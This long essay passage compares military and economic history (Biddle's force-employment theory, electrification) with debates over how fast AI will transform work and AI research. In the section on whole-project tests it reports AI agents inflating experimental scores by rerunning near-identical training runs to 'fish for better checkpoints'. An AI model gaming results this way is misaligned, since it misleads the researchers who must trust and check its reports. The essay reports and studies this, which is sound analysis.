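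The two cases are evidence mainly against the idea that the weapons of an age favour either attackers or defenders across the board. Attackers broke through in 1918 with weapons that supposedly favoured defence, and failed in 1944 with weapons that supposedly favoured attack. *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* (Biddle, 2022) extends the pattern to many other campaigns and to the war in Ukraine. Iraqi armour, for example, bogged down against even moderately deep Iranian defences at Khorramshahr and Abadan in 1980 and 1981. Biddle argues that quick victories such as those of 1940 and 1967 needed a defender who lacked depth, reserves, concealment or the will to fight. The will to fight fits less well than the others, because motivation is not one of the methods of the modern system and an army can have either without the other.

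### Why the coalition lost so few people in 1991

The third case, the Gulf War, looks like the best evidence for technology. A coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed a defending Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 people, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of the Israeli death rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Most published forecasts of coalition losses were more than ten times too high.

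Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, goes through the usual explanations and finds that none of them works alone:

- *Air power had already destroyed the Iraqi army.* About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that are known to have fought back. That was more tanks than Israel's whole army had in 1967.
- *American tanks were too good.* The US Marines mainly used M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its modern M1A1s. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, M1A1 units almost always lost to an opposing force that simulated the Soviet-designed T-72 tanks Iraq used.
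- *The Iraqis were incompetent.* They were, but so were several earlier armies that still inflicted much heavier losses.

The evidence from the training centre is weaker than it looks, because the opposing force always fights on the same ground and knows it far better than visiting units do. Even so, the quality of the Marines' tanks does not easily explain their results.

Biddle argues that new weapons let the coalition punish Iraqi mistakes far more severely than any earlier army could have. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand gave away their positions from thousands of metres off and did not stop shells, which American crews saw pass through both the sand and the vehicle behind it. Iraqi forward posts also failed to warn the main force. One captured lieutenant said he first knew of the attack when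 the turret of the tank next to him blew off.

The coalition's technology contributed in less obvious ways. Iraqi crews had learned from weeks of bombing that their vehicles were targets, so many were in shelters when the ground attack came and ran for their tanks too late. In one sector, about 18 minutes passed between the first American contact with the main Iraqi line and the first observed return fire.

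### Refighting the Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle could test his argument because researchers had reconstructed one of the battles in detail. On 26 February 1991, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment, each a company-sized unit, met a larger Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm near a map line called 73 Easting. The troops destroyed the brigade and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre, worked with the military to record what each vehicle did from minute to minute. Analysts could then rerun the battle in an Army simulation called Janus and change one feature at a time.

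Biddle reports a base case and seven variations. The variations change two American advantages, thermal sights and control of the air, and two Iraqi mistakes, exposed positions and the failure to give warning. The last variation also makes the American advance less skilful.

| American side | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both advantages (the battle as fought) | Both | 2 |
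| Both advantages | None | Almost 50 |
| Both advantages | No warning | 5 |
| Both advantages | Exposed positions | About 2 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed positions | 39 |
| Control of the air only | Both | 16 |
| Neither advantage | Both | 40 |
| Both advantages, but a strung-out advance | Both | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles despite having every technical advantage. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis, because the Americans could still exploit the other. In the sandstorm, thermal sights let the Americans see more than 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis, but Iraqi tanks in proper positions stayed hidden below ground until their own crews saw a target. The shooting therefore started at short range, and the advantage mostly disappeared.

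Technology also mattered in the runs. With the same two mistakes, American losses rose from 2 vehicles to 40 when the analysts took away both advantages. Biddle's theory leaves room for weapons to matter, and he writes that the coalition could not have won with so few losses without the new ones. In a 2005 review of the book, Kugler reads him as giving force employment as big a role as numbers and technology, a more modest claim than many people attribute to him.

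This result calls for caution because the "no mistakes" run assumed more than better digging and a working radio. Janus gives every crew American-level competence unless the analysts introduce an error. The real Iraqis were bad at shooting and at maintaining their vehicles, so fixing those two faults alone would not have saved them. The result is also sensitive to detail. When the US Army ran its own version with tanks in simple pits that always left the turret showing, a better Iraqi defence helped much less.

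The third problem is that none of the eight runs pairs weaker American technology with an Iraqi defence free of mistakes (the top left cell of the invented table). Without that run, the simulations can show that skill greatly reduces the value of advanced weapons, but not how much value remains. Biddle's claim that new weapons change little between skilled armies has to rest on other evidence.

### Would the coalition have won anyway?

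Daryl Press objected that either better technology or better skill would have been enough on its own to produce the result of the Gulf War. At the Burqan oil field, lightly equipped Marines beat an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which suggested to Press that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, he thought American tanks were so well protected that no degree of Iraqi skill would have helped.

Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Burqan was mainly a defensive battle, while most of the coalition's fighting consisted of attacks on prepared positions. Defenders had often beaten off clumsy attacks with few losses. At Wadi al-Batin the Iraqis destroyed four M1A1s by hitting their thinner side and rear armour, so skilled Iraqi crews who could get more such shots might have done far better. Biddle also objected that Press was explaining a one-sided victory, when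 the surprise was that the coalition's losses were so much lower than any earlier attacker's.

Biddle has the stronger argument about losses, but Press's question of why the coalition won also matters. Almost nobody doubted that the coalition would win, and it probably would have won with older weapons, though with heavier losses. The interaction of skill and technology explains why its losses were so low, but explains less about why it won.

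### Six weapons that did not transform war

Biddle's theory gives him a reason to distrust claims that a weapon has transformed war. According to Greenwood's *What Military Revolution?*, Biddle's book lists six inventions whose effects military thinkers overestimated: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb.

Alfred Nobel predicted that dynamite would end war. Some theorists of the 1920s expected the bombing of cities to force a country to surrender within days or weeks, but Germany endured years of strategic bombing and increased its arms production until 1944.

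The torpedo is a mixed case. In the 1880s a group of French naval thinkers, the *jeune école*, expected small torpedo boats to make battleships obsolete. Other navies responded by designing the destroyer to sink these boats. But submarines armed with torpedoes later came close to cutting off Britain's supplies, and in the Second World War American submarines sank most of the merchant shipping Japan lost. The prediction was wrong about which vessel would carry the weapon and when.

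The machine gun and the aeroplane don't belong on a list of weapons that failed to transform war, unless the prediction was that they would do more than change how armies fight. Biddle starts from the point that firepower, much of it from machine guns, became so deadly that armies had to stop moving in dense formations. Armies that kept the old formations could not compete, so this was a transformation by the definition used here. The machine gun belongs on the list only if people predicted that it would end war or make attacks impossible. Aircraft did not win wars alone, but by 1944 an army without air cover could hardly move by day.

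The atom bomb is the strangest entry, because Biddle leaves nuclear war out of his theory. The bomb transformed relations between the great powers, but armies and air forces misjudged what it meant for ordinary fighting. The US Air Force concentrated on long-range nuclear bombing in the late 1940s and neglected the skills it needed in Korea, and the US Army later reorganised its divisions for nuclear battles that never happened.

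The list is better read as a record of failed predictions than as a list of unimportant weapons. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are on it, and they are also on Krepinevich's list of successes in The National Interest. The failed predictions are a useful warning, since armies can lose a great deal by believing such predictions. Owens names four armies that changed too fast or too much, including the British army of the late 1930s. But neither list can be used to work out how often such predictions are false alarms.

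### Can anyone measure skill before the battle?

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a symposium on Biddle's *Military Power* in June 2005, with reviews by Eliot Cohen, Lawrence Freedman, Martin van Creveld, and Horowitz and Rosen. Biddle responded in *Military Power: A Reply* (2005). In *Evolution or Revolution?* (2005), Horowitz and Rosen called the book a major contribution, in part because political scientists put power at the centre of their theories but often make little effort to understand where it comes from.

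A theory that explains victory by skill is circular if analysts call an army skilled because it won. Biddle tries to avoid this by judging skill from an army's conduct. At Wadi al-Batin, for example, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored a total of between 4 and 11 hits on American tanks. They fired from stationary positions at point-blank range against fully exposed targets, which is poor shooting regardless of who won. An observer could also have checked before the war whether the Iraqis dug in their tanks or trained their artillery to support them.

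This answers the crude form of the objection, but people who examine a defeated army already know that it lost, so they will naturally look for mistakes and treat the ones they find as decisive. Some of the mistakes also had technological causes. Iraqi crews were away from their tanks partly because coalition aircraft had driven them out, and someone who credits air power with the victory could cite that as evidence too. Biddle reasonably calls this an interaction between skill and technology, but it means that nobody can measure an army's skill entirely apart from its opponent's weapons.

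Statistics could help if researchers recorded how each army fought without reference to the result. Owens reports that force employment did better than numbers or technology in the statistical analysis in Biddle's book. But the standard databases mostly cover troops, weapons, money and casualties, and Biddle complained in 1996 that nobody had studied military skill systematically. Grauer and Horowitz (2012) took up the problem in *What Determines Military Victory?*, which tests the modern system. Any such test depends on how well its coders can judge an army's methods from histories written by people who knew who had won.

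The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) notes that Biddle himself describes the record of predictions based on force employment as poor. He was referring to the informal judgements that officers and historians make about tactics, leadership and morale, which his theory was meant to improve. But even a theory that explains past battles well can be hard to use for prediction, because armies often hide their weaknesses, or do not know about them, until the fighting starts.

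### Battles, wars and other kinds of fighting

Owens largely agrees with Biddle, but thinks the most important criticism is that an army can fight more skilfully and still lose the war. Most military historians think the German army fought more skilfully than its opponents in both world wars, but Germany lost both. Operation Michael was a success for the modern system, but Germany was defeated eight months later. The Allies had more people, more factories and, on the whole, better strategy.

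Biddle's definition of military power partly answers the criticism. He is explaining which armies can take and hold ground, with what losses and how quickly, and he accepts that the outcome of a war depends on much else, including how badly each side wants to win. But he also writes that the usual measures of military strength predict military outcomes no better than a coin toss. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), a study of wars between states, finds that relative military capability predicts victory more strongly and consistently than wealth or democracy. The disagreement may come partly from different measures and sets of wars. Still, the finding is a good reason not to dismiss numbers, especially in a long war, when the side with more resources has time to learn.

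The theory also covers only conventional warfare, excluding guerrilla and nuclear conflict, according to a review of *Military Power*. Its main evidence comes from land battles, where soldiers can hide in trenches, woods and buildings. Ships on the open sea and aircraft in clear sky have much less cover, so a longer-range missile or a better radar may matter more there. Skill still matters, because crews can use decoys, jamming, low flight and surprise. But Biddle's results may not carry over unchanged to air and sea battles, and they carry over least to nuclear war. Dispersal can reduce an army's losses from a nuclear weapon, but it does not protect the country's cities, and the danger to cities is what makes nuclear threats so powerful.

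Even on land, the argument depends on the limits of sensors and weapons. In 1996 Biddle wrote that his conclusions rested on the technology of 1991, and that future weapons might invalidate them. The most direct threat to the argument would be sensors that could reliably find dispersed, well-hidden troops and weapons cheap enough to attack each one. With both, soldiers could no longer survive by hiding, and the modern system would lose much of its value even for armies that had mastered it.

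## The view that broad technologies transform slowly

In Biddle's account, two armies with the same weapons get different results because one has learned better methods. Many economists similarly argue that people can own a new technology for decades and gain little from it, then gain a great deal once they have rebuilt their work around it. If AI follows that pattern, it will transform most fields, but slowly.

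The argument is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which keep improving, spread through most sectors and prompt further inventions. In *Engines of Power*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out that such a technology must have many different uses as well as being widespread. Almost every industry uses computers, for jobs as different as storing records and playing films. Screws are also widespread, but they do not qualify because they only fasten things.

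An ordinary improvement makes one input cheaper and leaves production as it was, which is an efficiency gain. A general-purpose technology gives people a reason to change production itself. Most of its benefit comes from the inventions and changes that people make in response, so the benefit is slow to arrive. Bell Labs developed the transistor largely for the benefit of telephone companies, but they took much longer to adopt it than the makers of hearing aids and computers, who were using it within a decade.

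Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, argue that AI could have all three properties of a general-purpose technology. They work for Google, which sells AI, but they apply a fairly strict standard. They note that blockchain and nanotechnology were once candidates too but have so far proved much narrower. Calling a young technology general-purpose is therefore partly a forecast.

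### How electricity changed the factory

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. Owners built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short. The whole system kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop an entire floor.

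The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how American factories adopted electricity. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied just under 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing. Many factory owners who bought a motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little energy because the shafts and belts wasted as much as before.

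Some owners then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The large gains came when owners put a separate motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive. They could take down the shafts, move into single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They also changed how they hired and trained people, because workers had more control over their machines. Motors supplied 55 percent of manufacturing horsepower by 1919, but the surge in productivity came only in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened.

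Motors had therefore passed the halfway mark before most of the benefit appeared, so counting motors would have been a poor way to judge how far the transformation had gone. Electricity's share of horsepower in German manufacturing rose at about the American pace, from 20 percent in 1907 to 76 percent in 1933, but German factories stayed less productive than American ones. Ding and Dafoe attribute this to the inefficient way German firms fitted electricity into their work.

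Factory owners had reasons to delay electrification, since their old factories still worked and electricity became cheap only after utilities had built large steam turbines. The evidence on productivity is also more mixed than the usual account. Ding and Dafoe cite one study of five countries that questions whether electrification raised productivity much, and a later study, measuring adoption by patents, that finds a general productivity gain.

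### Electricity in war

Ding and Dafoe apply the economic argument to armed forces. They use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the long process by which a technology like electricity changes military effectiveness, and distinguish it from a revolution in military affairs (RMA).

| | RMA | General-purpose military transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A fairly narrow set of weapons and methods | Many improvements across almost every branch |
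| Route to military power | New ways of fighting | New ways of fighting, plus higher output from industry |
| Timing | Often one or two decades | Several decades |
| Who gains most | Forces that find the right concepts and organisation | Forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology |

The contrast in timing is the weakest of the four, since Krepinevich's naval revolution took about half a century.

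Electricity changed war through searchlights, gunnery and above all communications, but people who expected it to change war mostly expected a weapon. In 1911 an American magazine depicted the war of 1950 as a contest of electrical waves that could destroy everything in their path over hundreds of miles. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, understood electricity as well as anyone in uniform, yet in 1904 he wrote that radio had no military use.

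Radio took decades to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried radio sets by 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Radar depends on the reflection of radio waves, which Hertz also found in 1888, but it became important only in the Second World War.

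Some effects came much earlier. The Prussian army mobilised quickly in 1870 partly because of its telegraph service, before engineers had a practical industrial dynamo. Others came much later. Ding and Dafoe date the US Army's adoption of electrically fired guns to the miniguns of the Vietnam War, though this late date may show only that the army had little need for them before. The apparent length of the delay depends heavily on which use of electricity one picks.

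The most original part of their argument is that an army's ability to benefit from a broad technology depends on civilian industry. Before 1914 the Russian army sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. It did well in a few areas, such as electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and its industry could not replace the foreign parts that stopped arriving when war broke out. At Tannenberg in 1914 the Germans followed Russian movements through poorly protected radio messages and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain, which had far more electrical engineers, read German naval signals throughout the war.

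Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so Ding and Dafoe try to isolate the effect of the electrical industry by comparing the two countries' submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia nearly kept up with Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and Ding and Dafoe conclude that general backwardness does not explain its failure with electricity. The comparison helps, but it is imperfect because submarines ran on electric motors when submerged and Russia depended on Germany for their engines.

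Ding and Dafoe infer that AI's largest military effects will probably come from many improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing, more than from autonomous weapons. They expect the advantage to go to countries with many competent AI engineers, even if other countries have more star researchers. Their view contradicts the common expectation that commercial AI will spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies.

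Their best-known estimate is that the gains from AI could take until around the 2050s to arrive. They start from the breakthroughs in deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) in the early 2010s and add the roughly forty years that electricity took. The date is better read as a reference point than as a forecast, because it rests on a single historical case and, as they acknowledge, the wait for gains from a new general-purpose technology seems to have shortened over time.

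### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change from AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society through the same stages as earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, and that people can stay in control of it. A normal technology can still have major effects. Narayanan has since put AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would make it transformative AI even by Karnofsky's definition.

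They separate stages that people often run together. The examples below come from Narayanan's World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make AI systems more capable | Large language models | Computing power; researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Applications | Companies turn the methods into products | A code editor with AI built in | Unreliable results; know-how that nobody has written down |
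| Adoption | People start to use the products | Individuals making simple apps | The time it takes to learn and to change habits |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Regulation; the need for many people to change together |

Methods can advance suddenly while the later stages of putting them to use remain as slow as before. Developers needed more than two decades to bring self-driving cars into service because the cars had to prove safe in easier conditions before they could practise in harder ones. A chess program, by contrast, can learn by playing itself for a few hours because its mistakes harm no one.

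Unreliability partly explains the gap between methods and applications. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, succeeds 70 percent of the time. If it always succeeds on the same tasks, a company can give it those and keep the rest for people. If it may fail on any task, the company has to check all its work. The agent would get the same score on the usual tests in either case. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, reports that the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically over about two years while their reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

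Narayanan uses programming to explain why a very capable tool can have a modest effect. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest was deciding what to build and testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, a project would still take about two thirds as long as before. People who expect faster change dispute the assumption that AI won't also speed up the rest of the work.

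Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and military competition has its own dynamics. Ding and Dafoe therefore give the fuller argument that broad technologies transform war slowly.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

The central claim has stayed the same since 2025, but the argument around it has changed, mainly in its treatment of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The original essay gave this little space. A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan was presenting the framework as correct unless some discontinuity of that kind occurs.

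In November 2026 they helped to found STABL, a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they report that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, since expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They also now treat obstacles differently. Clinical trials delay new medicines however quickly AI can design them, but they want to find out whether regulators could speed up the trials. A forecast based on how long institutions took to change in the past is less reliable if people set out to change them faster.

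Narayanan now expects economically transformative AI within a couple of decades. He thinks that today's models already have much of the necessary ability, and that people will gradually deal with the remaining obstacles even if the models stop improving.

### A billion users, and what they do

Critics of this view point out that AI has spread much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and more than a billion people now use AI, about four years after its release. Anyone with a phone could try a chatbot the day it came out, whereas electricity needed power stations and wiring first.

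Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a product is different from using it, and that how long people use it and for what matters more. A survey in August 2024 found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. ChatGPT's early growth also slowed after it reached 100 million users, and a year later it had about 200 million.

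They have also partly changed their view of the feeling of unprecedented speed. They first attributed it to a bias towards whatever change people are living through, but later decided it had a real basis, because new AI features reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

The distinction between access and use is sound, and the history of the electric motor supports it. But the figures are dated, since the survey of working hours is more than two years old and predates the wide use of AI agents. Revenue is another measure of how much people use AI, because they rarely keep paying for something they hardly use. The revenue of the leading AI companies has grown about as fast as any on record. A small share of working hours can also matter a great deal if those hours are spent on research or software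 that many other people use.

Other critics accept that change may be slow but deny that this makes AI normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong essay, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. That is logically correct, because how fast a technology changes things and what kind of technology it is are separate questions. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for AI systems if they will be able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, as Narayanan seems to expect.

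The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything a person can do. Narayanan answers that the remaining obstacles are mostly outside the models. This is convincing for obstacles such as clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years because patients have to take a drug before anyone knows what it does. It is less convincing for obstacles such as writing down a firm's unwritten know-how or connecting AI to the firm's old software, because a more capable AI could do some of that work.

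### Why the first years settle so little

The slow view is hard to test early because it predicts about the same start as the sceptics and about the same end as the enthusiasts. As an invented example, suppose the gain in output per worker, in percent, follows a logistic curve, which grows by a nearly constant proportion each year at first and then levels off. After t years the gain is C / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where C is the eventual gain, r sets the speed of growth and m is the year in which half the gain has arrived. Sceptics expect a final gain of 5 percent (r = 0.3, m = 15). Enthusiasts expect 100 percent, reached quickly (r = 0.6, m = 15), and supporters of the slow view expect 100 percent, reached slowly (r = 0.3, m = 25).

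| Years since the start | Sceptic | Slow transformation | Fast transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 4.1% | 18.2% | 95.3% |
| 40 | 5.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% |

After five years, no economic statistic could distinguish the three forecasts. After ten, the fast forecast is distinguishable, but the sceptical and slow-transformation forecasts still differ by only 0.2 percentage points, well within the error of any real measurement. The gap between those two becomes clear only in the second decade.

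*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) finds that people are adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) agrees that AI is still marginal in everyday life, but he thinks the world is less than five years into a revolution that could take a century.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change people's minds about their view, because their forecast does not depend on how fast models improve. That is consistent, but it rules out much of the evidence that might have counted against them. It also lets someone who holds the slow view explain away twenty disappointing years by pointing out that electricity took forty.

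Better evidence would come from inside organisations. A sceptic in 1910 might have learned a lot about the 1920s by visiting the few factories that had already taken down their line shafts, but not much by counting electric motors.

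## The view that AI will not follow the historical pattern

Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they had the skill to build a factory around them, and armies can buy modern weapons without the junior leaders that the modern system needs. Economists call such skill a complement to the technology, because people need it to get the technology's full value.

AI may be different because it could also supply the skill needed to use it well. People had to work out how to redesign factories around electric motors and how to organise panzer divisions around tanks, but an AI system might be able to do the equivalent work itself.

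### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument has five premises:

1. Earlier technologies paid off slowly and unequally mainly because few people had the skill to find their best use.
2. AI systems will be able to do that skilled work in general, including planning, choosing tactics, redesigning organisations and learning from the results.
3. Once one AI system has a skill, anyone with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of it.
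4. AI systems will also do the research that improves AI, so these abilities will arrive sooner and keep growing.
5. No other shortage will hold the pace down to that of earlier technologies.

If all five are true, AI will transform most fields much faster than electricity did, and the skill of the people who own it will matter less.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, the claim that AI is a general substitute for skilled labour. Cheap copying achieves little without general skill. Spreadsheets gave every office cheap copies of a bookkeeper's arithmetic, but firms still needed people to decide what to do with the figures. When the skill is general, copying matters because it makes that skill plentiful. An army needs years to train each good staff officer, whereas an AI with the same skills could be copied once it was trained.

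Copies of an AI model still cost money to run. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents at a list-price cost of $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less, but at list prices skill is not yet plentiful for most organisations.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, mainly affects when AI would break from the historical pattern. If human researchers built a system that could do skilled work in general, the argument would still hold, but the break would come later. If AI kept improving at AI research but never learned to reorganise a hospital, hospitals would still need people to do that. Timing is still a large part of the disagreement with the slow view, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor name recursive self-improvement as the most likely way for their thesis to fail.

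The evidence that AI can substitute for human labour in general is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Office work at one small organisation is a narrow sample, though it should suit AI better than running a factory or a battalion.

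### How much AI research AI can do

AI research is the field where AI is most likely to supply the skill needed to use it well, because the researchers have the strongest models, know how to use them and do most of their work on computers. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, argues that AI already automates a major part of this research. Clark cites a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest tasks that models complete about half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by the spring of 2026, more than ten doublings.

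OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that its researchers hand to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two- to four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the estimated rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, which could explain part of the rise. Success rates also vary widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

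A success rate of 46 percent is impressive for a single task, but a project requires many tasks to succeed. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and each succeeded independently, agents would complete all five unaided about 2 percent of the time. Real projects allow second attempts, but someone has to notice that the first one failed. An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

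Agents may be starting to contribute ideas too. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the initial training of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

None of this measures whether AI itself is improving faster. METR tried to find out by spending eleven weeks inside Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

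*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

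If AI took over a share *s* of researchers' working time, did that work instantly and changed nothing else, research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. According to Anthropic's own index, which relies partly on ratings by its model Claude, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Putting 26 percent into the formula gives a speed-up of 1.35. A share of 50 percent gives 2, and 90 percent gives 10. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from the last tasks to be automated, so proponents can accept a modest start. The formula ignores computing power, which OpenAI names as another limit on its research and which does not grow just because agents have more ideas to test.

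### Two tests of whole projects

Two groups have tested whether agents can do the tasks that the arithmetic makes so important. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used for AI) and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent method that humans had developed and neither model had seen. In that method, an AI system teaches itself from its past mistakes.

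Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Two newer models did not match the human method either, even though their training data probably included it.

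The comparison is harsher than it looks because the human method is one that worked, and most human attempts at a new method presumably fail too. An agent that matched it on the first try would be doing better than a typical researcher. Inflated scores are a more serious problem because people have to check everything the agents report.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for experiments and full access to the web. They did all the engineering without human help. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

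The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They proposed directions close to those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and used less than half of their model budget. When automated reviewers criticised a paper, the agents added caveats and kept the design, roughly as factory owners did when they put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. The agents were weakest at noticing that an approach had failed and thinking of a different one, which is the work that premise 2 requires.

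Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's authors, also have a stake in the slow view. But a repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, and the research team has released its materials for others to judge. A more important limit is that the result, from the summer of 2026, may soon be out of date. AI companies have since released stronger models, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

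### Whether the replies delay the conclusion or defeat it

Even a perfect planner would have to wait for clinical trials and for new factories to be built. Some of the delay in adopting electricity also had nothing to do with skill, since cheap power arrived late. This undermines premise 1 a little, but for most fields it only means that the predicted change comes later. A ten-year trial delays each drug by ten years, but a hundred trials can run at once if there are enough patients and money, so a field could still change completely after the wait. The conclusion fails only where physical steps limit the total amount of work and AI cannot find a way around them.

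Legal and social limits depend on what people decide. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Partial limits may achieve less than they seem to. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, and computing power for experiments on it fell by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. A rule that covered every model would be harder to get around. A permanent rule of this kind could prevent AI from breaking with the historical pattern in the fields it covered, while a temporary one would delay the break.

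AI can transform a field even if rivals gain the same skill, because old methods can stop being competitive without anyone keeping a lead. This happened when every major navy built its own *Dreadnought*. The objection that rivals will catch up does refute the further claim that whoever has the best AI will win, at least where rivals can get a similar system quickly.

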